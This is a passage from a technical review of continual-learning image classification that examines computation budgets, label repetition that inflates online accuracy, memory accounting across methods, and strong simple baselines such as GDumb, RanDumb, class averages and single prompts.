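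These leads may be somewhat too large, since most methods used the hyperparameters from their original papers and might have done better with values tuned on CLOC. RWalk was one of the exceptions, as Ghunaim and colleagues raised its penalty strength from 0.1 to 2 after finding the published value too weak for this dataset.

### A fixed number of updates

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, fixed the computation at each stage and let every method store all earlier images. Their main benchmark started with a network pretrained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K, which stayed in storage. Another 1.2 million images from 1,000 new classes then arrived in 20 stages. The baseline could make 400 updates per stage in batches of 1,500, for a total of 600,000 images. That was 40% of the 1.5 million stored after the fifth stage, so a method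 had to select which images to train on even though it could keep them all.

To apply such a budget, a team has to convert every method's extra work into updates:

1. For each method, count the forward passes (computing outputs) and backward passes (computing weight changes) per update, including those of any extra network.
2. Count a forward pass as one unit and a backward pass as two, which is a common approximation.
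3. Fix the total number of units per task, and give each method as many updates as it can afford. Cheap methods should use the whole budget too.
4. Tune each method again for that budget, and shorten any learning-rate schedule to fit.
5. Repeat with a much smaller and a much larger budget.

For example, 400 ordinary updates cost 1,200 units:

| Type of method | Units per update | Updates for 1,200 units |
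|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 3 | 400 |
| Distillation from an earlier network | 4 | 300 |
| Scoring three stored images for each one used | 6 | 200 |
| Training only the last layer | about 1 | about 1,200 |

Prabhu and colleagues use these conversions except for distillation, which gets only 267 updates. They count the earlier network's forward pass as half of a full update, although by their own assumption it is a third. Counting it as a third would give 300 updates, as would Ghunaim and colleagues' figure of 1.33 for the relative computation of LwF. The distillation methods therefore used only about eight ninths of their computation budget.

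The Naive baseline samples equally from all stored classes and trains with an ordinary classification loss. The table gives the average accuracy of Naive and of the best distillation methods. Training on CGLM, a stream of 580,000 dated landmark photographs, uses 100 updates per stage.

| Stream | Naive | Distillation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, shuffled together | 55.9 | 54.9 | 1.0 |
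| New ImageNet classes, some at each stage | 64.9 | 64.0 | 0.9 |
| CGLM | 35.7 | 26.4 | 9.3 |

An extra 12% of updates might close the one-point gaps, but probably not the gap on CGLM. At the end of the CGLM stream, Naive's lead over distillation was 11.4 points with a budget of 40 updates per stage, but only 3.9 points with 400.

Other additions did no better overall. KMeans sampling, which picks a varied set of stored images, did clearly worse than drawing images at random, because the computation limit allowed it only half the updates. Methods that correct the output layer need almost no extra computation, so they kept all 400 updates. Some of them outperformed Naive in the early stages, but none did so consistently.

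Prabhu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested can outperform the baseline when computation is limited. The full storage matters for this conclusion, because distillation is meant to make up for missing images and here none are missing. The CLOC experiments partly address this concern, since ER also beat LwF there with a memory of only 10,000 of the 39 million images.

A count of operations can also be misleading, because two methods with the same count may take different times if one runs more easily in parallel or spends longer loading images. Measured time includes these effects but also depends on the hardware and the quality of the code, so both the count and the time are worth reporting.

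### High online accuracy from repeated labels

Ghunaim and colleagues base their results on online accuracy, a metric with a serious flaw. People often upload several photographs of the same place together, so consecutive labels in a stream are often the same.

In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested how much this helps with a classifier that ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few. On CGLM, which has 10,788 classes, repeating the last label gave about 50% online accuracy. On CLOC, predicting the most common of the last ten labels gave 17%, compared with 2% for random guessing.

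RWalk, PoLRS, MIR and GSS all scored below 17% on the fast CLOC stream. Comparing them with the blind classifier is slightly unfair, because it receives labels one at a time and they received them in batches of 128. Still, the comparison makes it hard to treat their scores, or even ER's 20.3%, as a measure of what the networks learned about photographs. A slow method also trains on older labels, so part of its penalty may come from losing the shortcut that recent labels provide.

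A neural network can exploit the repetition too. Hammoud and colleagues built a deliberately bad method called OverAdapt, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network and only on the newest images. It reached 82% online accuracy on CGLM, far above the published methods, but the final network scored 5% on images from the whole stream.

Their corrected metric, near-future accuracy, skips the next S images and tests on the one after them. Take the label sequence A A A B B B C C C. Repeating the last label is right for six of the eight labels that follow the first. If the test skips two images each time, the same rule is always wrong. On a real stream, the procedure is:

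1. Run the blind classifier with larger and larger values of S.
2. Stop at the smallest S where it does no better than random guessing. This was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.
3. Test every method on images that far ahead.

The smallest sufficient gap S is best because a longer gap gives the stream more time to change, and the metric is supposed to measure adaptation to recent data. With the correction, OverAdapt lost about 70 points on CGLM, while networks that trained on a random sample of all past images scored about the same as before.

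Simple methods still do well on the corrected metric, although plain replay doesn't always win. With one update per step, ACM did best on CGLM, at 29%. It labels an image by its nearest neighbours among stored features, without training the network. Plain replay and CosineFC, which changes only how replay's last layer computes its outputs, led on CLOC with about 13%. With ten updates per step on CGLM and five on CLOC, CosineFC led on both, with 38% and 16%. Hammoud and colleagues didn't retest MIR, GSS, PoLRS or RWalk in this comparison, so it remains uncertain how far those methods really trail ER on CLOC.

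Prabhu and colleagues' CGLM results don't have this problem, because they tested on separate images from all the classes so far.

### When many passes are reasonable

Some deployments allow many passes over the data. A shop that adds new products to its image classifier once a month can store that month's photographs and train on them overnight. If a method gets 52% with many passes and 10% with one, the shop can reasonably expect about 52%. Mai (2021) points out in a survey of online continual learning that many passes require storing all the data of the current task, which privacy rules or limited resources may prevent.

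Storing old images is rarely too expensive. Prabhu and colleagues estimate that a typical exemplar memory for CIFAR-100 costs about 0.02 cents a month on a commercial cloud service, while the computation for one iCaRL run costs about $8. For ImageNet-1K, they estimate 66 cents for storage and $500 for computation. They also argue that deleting images doesn't fully protect privacy, because researchers have reconstructed training images from a network's weights. A company with a legal duty to delete its images must still do so.

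If the shop can also keep the photographs from earlier months, it could use joint training each time instead. Continual learning is then worthwhile only if it saves computation, and the saving can be smaller than it looks. Retraining on all the CIFAR-100 images seen so far after each of ten tasks uses 5,000 images, then 10,000, and so on up to 50,000, or 275,000 in total for one pass at each stage. iCaRL uses 5,000 new images at each stage and, from the second stage onward, 2,000 stored ones, or 68,000 in total. If the earlier network also processes every image in every pass, iCaRL's updates take a third more computation from the second stage onward, which raises its total to the equivalent of 89,000 images.

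When both methods make 70 passes at each stage, iCaRL needs about a third of the computation of joint training. A team that can keep all its images should compare iCaRL with joint training for about 23 passes at each stage, which uses the same amount of computation.

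## Counting memory in the same unit for every method

Two methods that use the same amount of computation can need very different amounts of memory. Papers usually report memory as the number of stored images, which leaves out everything else a method keeps. For example, *Continual Learning with Support Boundary Experience Blending* (2025) compares two methods that each store 2,000 images. CLIB uses 301.1 MB, but FOSTER uses 634.3 MB because it also keeps four frozen networks. FOSTER's average accuracy was 3.6 points higher, and a reader who saw only the image count might credit the whole gain to a better algorithm.

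### Converting networks into images

An uncompressed colour image takes one byte for each of the three colour values of every pixel. A CIFAR image therefore takes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 bytes, and 2,000 of them take about 6.1 MB. A network weight normally takes four bytes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, used these sizes to convert a ResNet-32, the usual network for CIFAR-100, into images:

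463,504 weights × 4 bytes / 3,072 bytes per image ≈ 603 images

A method that stores no images can still use a lot of memory. EWC keeps an old value and an importance score for every weight, so with a ResNet-32 it needs as much extra memory as about 1,200 CIFAR images. A literal implementation that keeps both for each of nine earlier tasks needs nine times as much. The nine penalties can be merged into one, which avoids this increase.

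The conversion matters most for DER, which adds a network for every task. After ten tasks, it has nine more networks than iCaRL, and these take as much memory as about 5,430 images. Zhou and colleagues let iCaRL and the other replay methods store those extra images, so that every method used as much memory as DER. DER stored 2,000 images, or 20,000 on the full ImageNet. The table gives the final accuracies.

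| Benchmark | Images for replay methods | Replay | iCaRL | WA | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 7,431 | 55.6 | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 13,466 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| ImageNet-100, 11 tasks | 4,970 | 51.3 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-1000, 10 tasks | 22,672 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 57.4 |

The original DER paper reported leads of ten points or more. With equal memory, DER leads WA by only one point on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and it scores below plain replay with twenty tasks. It still leads WA by 12 and 15 points on the two ImageNet benchmarks.

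Image size explains much of this difference. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, so a ResNet-18 takes as much memory as only 297 images. If the memory for nine networks is used for images instead, a replay method can store 13% more images on ImageNet-1000 and almost four times as many on CIFAR-100.

DER does worse when memory is limited. At 7.6 MB, it only has room for tiny networks with two convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues' figures for accuracy per megabyte imply an average accuracy of about 54% for DER at this size, compared with 65% for WA.

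The class order in these comparisons came from a single random seed, and Cha and Cho often found a spread of about 1.5 points between orders, so a one-point lead is weak evidence. Extra images may also be a poor use of the memory. Zhou and colleagues found that iCaRL-type methods gained more from a larger network than from more images at 23.5 MB, but not at 12.4 MB. The replay methods in the table might therefore have done better if they could have used the extra memory for a larger network.

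### LibContinual's budget

Li and colleagues extended this accounting to more kinds of method in December 2025. They define a method's memory budget as everything it needs beyond the main network's own parameters, in megabytes, and distinguish five kinds of storage:

- Images, as in iCaRL and other replay methods.
- Features or gradients, such as the directions that GPM protects from later updates.
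- Old models, which EWC and WA use as a reference.
- Added parameters, such as adapters and RanPAC's projection.
- Prompts, as in L2P.

A method can use several kinds at once. iCaRL, for example, keeps images and uses an old copy of its network for distillation.

Li and colleagues then varied the memory budget and plotted final accuracy against it, showing methods with a fixed memory as single points. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% at 4 MB to 91.44% at 100 MB, while WA reached 82.28% at nearly 100 MB. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that iCaRL uses memory more efficiently. *MIITA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the performance of replay methods improved substantially with more storage and dropped sharply with little storage.

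However, 100 MB is a very large budget for CIFAR-10. iCaRL's two networks leave room for about 31,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the experiment is closer to joint training than to ordinary continual learning. The comparison with WA may not hold at smaller budgets. In Zhou and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, WA slightly outperformed iCaRL with equal memory.

Extra memory improved accuracy much less for methods that start from a pretrained model. On TinyImageNet, RanPAC's accuracy rose 1.2 points, from 88.33% to 89.55%, while its memory grew 27-fold, from 16 MB to 439 MB.

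### Reconstructing RanPAC's 439 MB

RanPAC's random projection turns the 768 features from its pretrained model into a longer list of numbers, usually 10,000 of them. RanPAC also keeps a square matrix that records how these numbers vary together, and a vector for each class. The vectors are sums over the class's training images, although people often call them averages. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet and four bytes per number, the total is:

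| Component | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 768 × 10,000 | 30.72 MB |
| Square matrix | 10,000 × 10,000 | 400 MB |
| Class vectors | 200 × 10,000 | 8 MB |
| Total | 109,680,000 | 438.72 MB |

This matches the 439 MB almost exactly. Li and colleagues explain their accounting in Appendix C, but it does not cover RanPAC, so the breakdown is an inference from the match. The same formula gives a list of about 1,570 numbers for the 16 MB version.

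The square matrix accounts for 91% of the memory, and halving the length of the list cuts the matrix to a quarter of its size. The large total therefore comes mostly from one adjustable setting, the length of the list. *RanPAC* (2023), which introduced the method, points out that the list need not be as long as 10,000.

### The 440 MB charged to L2P

Li and colleagues give two figures for L2P's memory that differ by a factor of about 900. They write that L2P uses over 440 MB on every benchmark and still does worse than CODA-Prompt, which uses less than 4% of that. This is their main example of memory that brings no benefit, but their appendix lists L2P at 491,920 bytes, or 0.49 MB.

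The smaller figure is easy to check. L2P has ten prompts, each made of five vectors of 768 numbers, and ten keys of 768 numbers that match images to prompts. That makes 38,400 + 7,680 = 46,080 numbers, which matches the count in the original L2P paper, *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (2021). An output layer for 100 classes adds 76,900, bringing the total to 122,980 numbers, or 491,920 bytes at four bytes each.

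The appendix doesn't explain the other 440 MB. The frozen pretrained model can't account for it, because its 86 million weights take only about 344 MB. The budget is also supposed to exclude the main network. CODA-Prompt also uses a frozen pretrained model, and Li and colleagues list its memory as 15.7 MB on CIFAR-100.

The 440 MB figure is therefore unfair to L2P and is probably a mistake. By the appendix's figure, CODA-Prompt uses about 32 times as much memory as L2P, so its higher accuracy may come partly from the extra memory.

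A smaller inconsistency is that the appendix's totals for iCaRL and GPM include the main network, which the definition excludes. Leaving the network out lowers iCaRL's total from 9.9 MB to 8.0 MB and GPM's from 50.2 MB to 23.4 MB. This could matter a great deal at the low end of iCaRL's curve, where a 4 MB budget leaves room for about 690 CIFAR images if the main network is excluded, but only about 70 if it is included.

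### Whether to count the pretrained model

A memory count can reasonably leave out the main network when all the methods use the same one. The L2P paper, for instance, compares L2P with experience replay on the same pretrained model. Replay with 50 stored images per class reached 82.5% on CIFAR-100, and L2P reached 83.8% with no stored images. The images take 15.4 MB and the prompts 0.18 MB, so L2P needs about 80 times less additional memory. With the 344 MB model included, L2P's total is only about 4% smaller. The saving is about 15 MB whether or not a device already has the model, but "80 times less memory" would mislead someone who has to install everything.

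The exclusion is harder to defend when one method starts from a pretrained model and another trains from scratch. RanPAC's 16 MB is far less than iCaRL's 100 MB, but it excludes a pretrained model that takes as much space as 112,000 CIFAR images, more than twice the CIFAR-100 training set. With that much memory, a team could keep every image and use joint training. Li and colleagues plot the two groups of methods separately, which avoids the worst of this problem.

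### Memory for training and memory for prediction

Some methods need part of their memory only at certain times. With iCaRL, the program can create the old network by copying the current one when a new task arrives, then delete the copy when training on that task ends. RanPAC also doesn't need its square matrix for prediction, and the original paper describes the matrix as required only during training. But RanPAC must keep the matrix between tasks, because it can't be rebuilt once the earlier images are gone.

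The next table separates the memory a method must keep for the next task from the memory it needs to label an image. It counts the main network but not frozen pretrained models. iCaRL and DER each store 2,000 images.

| Method and benchmark | Kept for the next task | Needed to predict |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | 8.0 MB | 1.9 MB |
| DER, CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 24.7 MB | 18.5 MB |
| RanPAC, TinyImageNet | 438.7 MB | 38.7 MB |
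| L2P, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 MB | 0.5 MB |

If a company trains on a server and sends only the finished classifier to its customers' phones, the last column matters most for the phones. Phones that have to learn new classes need the larger amount, plus working memory for gradients and intermediate values, which these totals leave out.

### Precision and image size

The number of bytes per value can change which method appears to use less memory. *Forget About It* (2025) proposes a method that keeps a second copy of the network instead of old images. For a model with 86 million weights, the copy takes 172 MB at two bytes per weight, which is 43% less than 2,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels (301 MB). At the usual four bytes per weight, it would take 344 MB, or 14% more than the images.

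RanPAC could save memory in a similar way. Its paper suggests restricting the random projection to two values, so that each entry takes one bit and the projection shrinks from 30.7 MB to about 1 MB. The square matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would save another 200 MB. Images can be compressed too. A fair comparison should let every method use such savings and should check that they don't reduce accuracy.

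Image size can distort the count even more. The 301.1 MB for CLIB is exactly the size of 2,000 images at 224 by 224 pixels, but the experiment used CIFAR-100, whose originals are 32 by 32. A program can store the originals in 6.1 MB and enlarge them when it loads them. FOSTER would then need about 55 times as much memory as CLIB, instead of twice as much.

A team can avoid most of these problems with a short procedure:

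1. List everything the method must keep between tasks, with the number of values and the bytes per value.
2. List separately what it needs during training and for prediction.
3. State whether the totals include the main network, and apply the same rule to every method.
4. Choose a small, a medium and a large budget, and let each method decide how to spend it, for example on images or on a larger network.
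5. Tune each method again at each budget and report all the results.

Step 4 doesn't work for every method. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) objects that adding images to equalise memory is incompatible with methods designed to store no images. A plot can still show these methods as single points next to other methods at the same memory budget, as Li and colleagues' plots do.

### Cheap storage and private data

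A more basic objection is that storage is so cheap, by Prabhu and colleagues' estimates, that nobody needs to save these megabytes. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) similarly calls GPU time the main bottleneck. *Resource Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (2025) counters that storage is still expensive on some devices, at about $0.49 per gigabyte on an iPhone against $0.06 for a computer's solid-state drive. Even at the iPhone price, RanPAC's 439 MB costs only about 21 cents. The total would be large across a million phones, but 21 cents would rarely decide which method to use on a single phone.

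The objection is strongest for images, which can stay on a cheap disk until training needs them. DER's networks, by contrast, all have to run for every prediction, so they also take up fast memory and computing time. A megabyte of old networks can therefore use more resources than a megabyte of old images, which a single total doesn't show.

Privacy can matter more than either. A hospital that must delete its patients' scans may still be allowed to keep prompts or class averages. Even these need care, since the average of a class with only one scan is just that scan's features.

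Many methods are much less accurate without stored images. In *Forget Forgetting*'s CIFAR-100 experiments, most methods averaged 69% to 74% with room to store 40% of the data, but only 25% to 53% with no stored images. The hospital should therefore compare methods under a rule that forbids stored images, because rankings at equal megabytes may favour methods that it can't use.

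## Comparing with simple baselines

Even when methods use equal memory and computation, beating a weak baseline shows little. Many papers include sequential fine-tuning, which forgets so much that almost any method beats it. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares methods that start from the same pretrained network. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, fine-tuning reached 33.61% and the prompt method L2P reached 83.83%, a gain of 50 points. But a baseline that only averages the network's features for each class, without training the network, reached 83.70%, so the prompts added 0.13 points to what the network could already do.

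A published gain counts only to the extent that the new method outperforms the best simple method with access to the same stored images, pretrained network and knowledge of the task. The simple method may use less of this information, but not more.

### GDumb: training on the memory alone

GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", is a replay method that trains only on its stored images. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, in *GDumb* (2020), describe this procedure:

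1. Choose a memory size, k images.
2. When an image arrives, divide k by the number of classes seen so far. This is the quota for each class.
3. If the image's class is new or below its quota, store the image. If the memory is full, first delete a random image from the largest class.
4. Otherwise, discard the image.
5. When someone needs predictions, train a new network from random weights on the stored images only.

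A memory with room for six images first fills with six of class A. Images of class B then replace three of these, and when class C arrives, each class is reduced to two. Because the network is retrained from scratch each time, it has no earlier learning to forget.

Prabhu and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, without tuning, and compared GDumb with other methods in ten experimental settings taken from earlier papers. These are final accuracies from six of the comparisons:

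| Setting | Stored images | Best other method | GDumb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass | 500 | MIR, 87.6 | 91.9 | +4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one pass | 1,000 | MIR, 49.3 | 61.3 | +12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, one pass, blurred task boundaries | 500 | GSS, 29.6 | 45.8 | +16.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, many passes, task number given | 9,000 | PackNet, 56.0 | 57.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100, one pass, task number given | 1,105 | Tiny ER, 68.5 | 60.3 | −8.2 |
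| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, many passes | 2,000 | BiC, 46.9 | 24.1 | −22.8 |

GDumb's wins reflect badly on the other replay methods, because GDumb ignores most of the data. On CIFAR-10, MIR could store just as many images and also trained on the rest of the stream, yet it finished 12 points lower. In the last row, BiC instead leads GDumb by 23 points. GDumb kept only 20 of the 500 training images per class there, so the lead is a fair measure of what BiC learned from the other 480.

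The Tiny ImageNet result is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a lead of at least seven points over all ten other methods, but PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task and stores no images, is only 1.3 points behind. GDumb also used a different network on this dataset.

Another result is hard to explain. In a version of CIFAR-100 that starts with 50 classes and adds one at a time, GDumb's average accuracy was 58.4%, slightly above the 58.0% of the standard version of PODNet. GDumb had to separate at least 50 classes at every stage, with only 20 images of each. With the same number of images per class, its final accuracy in the 20-task version was 24.1%. Prabhu and colleagues write that the one-at-a-time version starts with a network trained on the first 50 classes, so GDumb may have started from that network too. If so, it wasn't training from scratch on its memory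 alone, and this result isn't comparable with the others.

Beating a replay method also doesn't show which part of it is at fault. The method may have trained too little. In the paper's supplement, Prabhu and colleagues used a different network and varied the number of passes over a memory of 500 CIFAR-10 images. GDumb reached 28.4% after 8 passes, 39.9% after 64 and 46.4% after 256. MIR had reached 40.0% with the same memory size. The 256 passes process 128,000 images, counting repeats, which is more than twice the number in the CIFAR-10 training set. GDumb also used CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and reduces overfitting. A replay method with as many updates and the same augmentation might close much of the gap.

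GDumb's speed advantage also depends on how often predictions are needed. Training took 60 seconds, against 449 for A-GEM on a faster graphics card, but that is the time to train one network. Someone who needs predictions after each of 20 tasks has to train 20 networks.

Starting from a pretrained network also changes the result. *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Equally in Continual Learning?* (2022) notes an earlier finding that networks trained from scratch did best when they were trained only in a separate phase after the stream. Pretrained networks did best when they were trained in both phases. GDumb is therefore a strong test for small memories and networks trained from scratch, but it can be too easy to beat in other settings.

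*FETCH* (Weißflog, Protzel and Neubert, 2024) modifies GDumb to use a pretrained network, freezing the early layers and storing their outputs instead of images. This version beat the original GDumb at every memory size on CIFAR-100, but the original did better on CIFAR-10 when storage was plentiful.

### RanDumb: random features of raw pixels

GDumb can't test methods that store no images. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, propose a baseline for those, called RanDumb. It trains no neural network:

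1. Write the image as a list of pixel values, x. A CIFAR image has 3,072 of them.
2. Multiply the list by fixed random vectors ω₁, ω₂ and so on, and take the cosine and sine of each result. This gives a new list φ(x) of 25,000 numbers.
3. Update the average of φ for the image's class, μ, and a covariance matrix S, which records how the 25,000 numbers vary together.
4. For a test image, pick the class with the smallest distance (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ).

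After step 2, the dot product of two images' lists approximates exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), where γ is a fixed scale. The exponential is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as their pixels differ more. The S⁻¹ in step 4 decorrelates the features, so a direction in which all images vary a lot counts for less. The program adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of S to keep the inverse stable.

These steps don't depend on the order of the images, so dividing the classes into tasks differently doesn't change RanDumb's accuracy. The table gives final accuracies after one pass with one class per task. VAE-GC is a generative classifier, and PEC trains a separate small network for each class.

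| Method | Stored images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 500 | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb | 500 | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| VAE-GC | 0 | 84.0 | 42.7 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| PEC | 0 | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 0 | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | all | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

RanDumb beats every continual method here except PEC on CIFAR-10. It does less well against methods with more memory. With 1,000 stored images, GDumb reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10, and VR-MCL, a replay method with two nested training loops, scored 13.3% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with RanDumb's 11.6%. OnPro, which uses contrastive training, beat RanDumb by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 with only 100 stored images, but trailed it by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100 with 500.

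The other methods' figures come from earlier papers, and better tuning can raise them. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues tuned plain replay with 2,000 stored images, and it roughly matched RanDumb on CIFAR-100.

Prabhu and colleagues conclude that online methods learn worse features than a random transform provides. Their own ablation makes this less certain. On CIFAR-100, random features without decorrelation reached only 12.0%, no better than plain replay, while raw pixels with decorrelation reached 19.0%. Much of RanDumb's lead therefore comes from its decorrelated classifier, which most of the trained networks didn't have. A cleaner test would put the same classifier on top of the features those networks learned.

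The RanDumb baseline needed some tuning too. It used a higher λ for harder datasets, and on miniImageNet the lowest λ would have cut its lead over PEC from 2.8 points to 0.9.

RanDumb is simple, but it uses a lot of memory. At four bytes per number, its 25,000 by 25,000 covariance matrix takes 2.5 GB, about 16 times as much as the CIFAR-100 training set. Using 1,000 features shrinks the matrix to 4 MB, the size of about 1,300 CIFAR images, but lowers accuracy by seven points. A method that is less accurate than RanDumb may therefore still be the better choice on a device with little memory.

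### Class averages on a frozen network

A pretrained network provides much better features than a random one does. Pelosin (2022), in *Simpler is Better*, classified images by their nearest class average on frozen networks a few months before Janson and colleagues did. The method passes each training image through the network once, averages the features for each class, and labels a test image with the class whose average is closest. Learning new tasks doesn't change the averages of old classes.

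Janson and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, including one made of five different datasets. All the methods in this table store no images:

| Benchmark | EWC | L2P | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 47.01 | 83.83 | 83.70 |
| CORe50 | 74.82 | 78.33 | 83.23 |
| Five datasets | 50.93 | 81.14 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.00 | 61.57 | 55.56 |

L2P's six-point lead over the simple baseline on ImageNet-R is the only large one. On CORe50, training the prompts gave a result five points worse than using the network unchanged.

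In *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models*, Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2023) call their version SimpleCIL and compare features by the angle between them. They also propose APER, which trains a small set of added weights to adapt the network on the first task only, then freezes everything. APER joins the features of the original and adapted networks into one list and uses class averages for all tasks. The next table gives final accuracies and includes LAE, which combines a quickly changing set of adapters with a slowly changing one.

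| Dataset | CODA-Prompt | LAE | SimpleCIL | APER with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.96 | 87.62 | 81.26 | 85.15 |
| CUB | 73.37 | 77.78 | 86.73 | 86.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 55.08 | 63.17 | 54.55 | 64.33 |
| ImageNet-A | 36.47 | 46.41 | 49.44 | 49.57 |
| ObjectNet | 53.29 | 50.57 | 53.59 | 55.24 |
| OmniBenchmark | 68.09 | 70.63 | 73.15 | 74.37 |
| VTAB | 83.02 | 84.39 | 84.38 | 84.35 |

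SimpleCIL beats CODA-Prompt on five of the seven datasets, including by 13 points on both CUB and ImageNet-A. LAE clearly beats SimpleCIL on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. Zhou and colleagues write that APER consistently outperforms SimpleCIL, but this version of APER gains more than two points only on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R. On CUB, none of their five versions of APER has a higher final accuracy than SimpleCIL.

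Later papers keep finding that class averages are hard to beat. *Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) compared them with a method called DSDM, using features from a small pretrained network (ResNet-18) for both. Class averages were slightly better on CIFAR-10 and much better on CORe50, but worse on CIFAR-100. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) suggests that further training may degrade the pretrained features.

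A baseline that classifies images by comparing them with class averages involves no random choices, yet three teams using it with the same type of network got 80.7%, 81.3% and 83.7% on CIFAR-100. The weights, the image preparation or the distance measure must have differed. Copying the baseline's score from another paper can therefore create or hide a gap of three points.

The other detail, how the output layer is trained, matters far more. When Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary output layer on the frozen features, task by task, it finished at 17.72%. Another team got 83.1% with an output layer on frozen features. Its program ignored the outputs of other tasks during training, so new tasks didn't push down the scores of old classes. The features were about as good in both cases, but the ordinary output layer had forgotten earlier tasks. A paper that used that layer as the frozen baseline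 would report a gain about 65 points too large.

### Prompt selection that hardly selects

In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed check of prompt methods so far. They put all the methods into one code base with the same pretrained network and comparable training settings.

L2P and DualPrompt are supposed to prevent forgetting by choosing different prompts for different images. A frozen copy of the network computes features for the image, and the program selects the prompts whose keys are closest to those features. CODA-Prompt instead uses learned weights to combine its prompts. If this works as intended, images from different tasks should get different prompts.

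Thede and colleagues measured how similar each test image's prompt was to the average prompt, on a scale where 100 means that every image gets the same one. Before training, the similarity was below 30. They then replaced the selecting network with one that had already trained on all the tasks together, which should make the selection much better. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

| | L2P | DualPrompt | CODA-Prompt |
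|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, normal selection | 96.9 | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy, normal selection | 85.0 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Similarity, better-informed selection | 93.2 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Accuracy, better-informed selection | 84.9 | 84.4 | 79.8 |

The methods had learned to give almost every image the same prompt. Better-informed selection made the prompts more varied, but it didn't help L2P or DualPrompt and lowered CODA-Prompt's accuracy by more than six points. On ImageNet-R, it lowered the accuracy of all three. Thede and colleagues attribute the losses to specialised prompts fitting the newest task too closely, which increases forgetting.

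Removing selection is a more direct test of its value than measuring prompt similarity, since even small differences between prompts might matter. Without selection, L2P reached 86.5% on CIFAR-100 and 69.4% on ImageNet-R, compared with 85.0% and 68.4% with it. The differences are about as large as the spread between runs or smaller, so selection probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

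This leaves ordinary parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the rest. Thede and colleagues built the simplest version they could, OnlyPrompt, which uses one prompt of 768 numbers for all images. HiDe-Prompt, a newer method, learns separate prompts for each task. The table gives mean final accuracy over nine datasets, calculated from the results for each dataset.

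| Method | Trained numbers, without the output layer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0 | 66.0 |
| DualPrompt | 253,000 | 64.6 |
| L2P | 46,100 | 65.6 |
| CODA-Prompt | 150,000 | 66.3 |
| LAE | 84,500 | 67.2 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 384,000 | 69.3 |
| OnlyPrompt | 768 | 69.4 |

OnlyPrompt has the highest accuracy on four of the nine datasets and uses 500 times fewer trained parameters than HiDe-Prompt. The first row shows that an output layer on the frozen network, with no prompts, does about as well as L2P and CODA-Prompt and better than DualPrompt.

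Thede and colleagues tested HiDe-Prompt without its usual correction of the output layer, which may have lowered its scores, but it still led OnlyPrompt by 2.8 points on ImageNet-R and 4.0 on CUB.

Prompt methods may work mainly because they train so few parameters. If a network trains too few, it can't adapt, and if it trains too many, it forgets. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, training anywhere from about 190 to 19,000 parameters worked well. This would explain why such different designs get similar results.

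EWC also becomes useful here, although it failed badly without task labels when networks were trained from scratch. Adding it to OnlyPrompt raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 73.0% to 75.3%, close to HiDe-Prompt's 75.8%. The gains on CIFAR-100 and ObjectNet were half a percentage point or less.

### What training on every task adds

Thede and colleagues' results don't support the claim that frozen features and class averages always perform best, so there may still be good reason to train on later tasks. The next table compares class averages, a trained output layer, two methods that adapt only on the first task (APER and RanPAC), and OnlyPrompt with five prompt vectors, which trains on every task.

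| Dataset | Class averages | Output layer | APER | RanPAC | OnlyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 53.3 | 66.0 | 54.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
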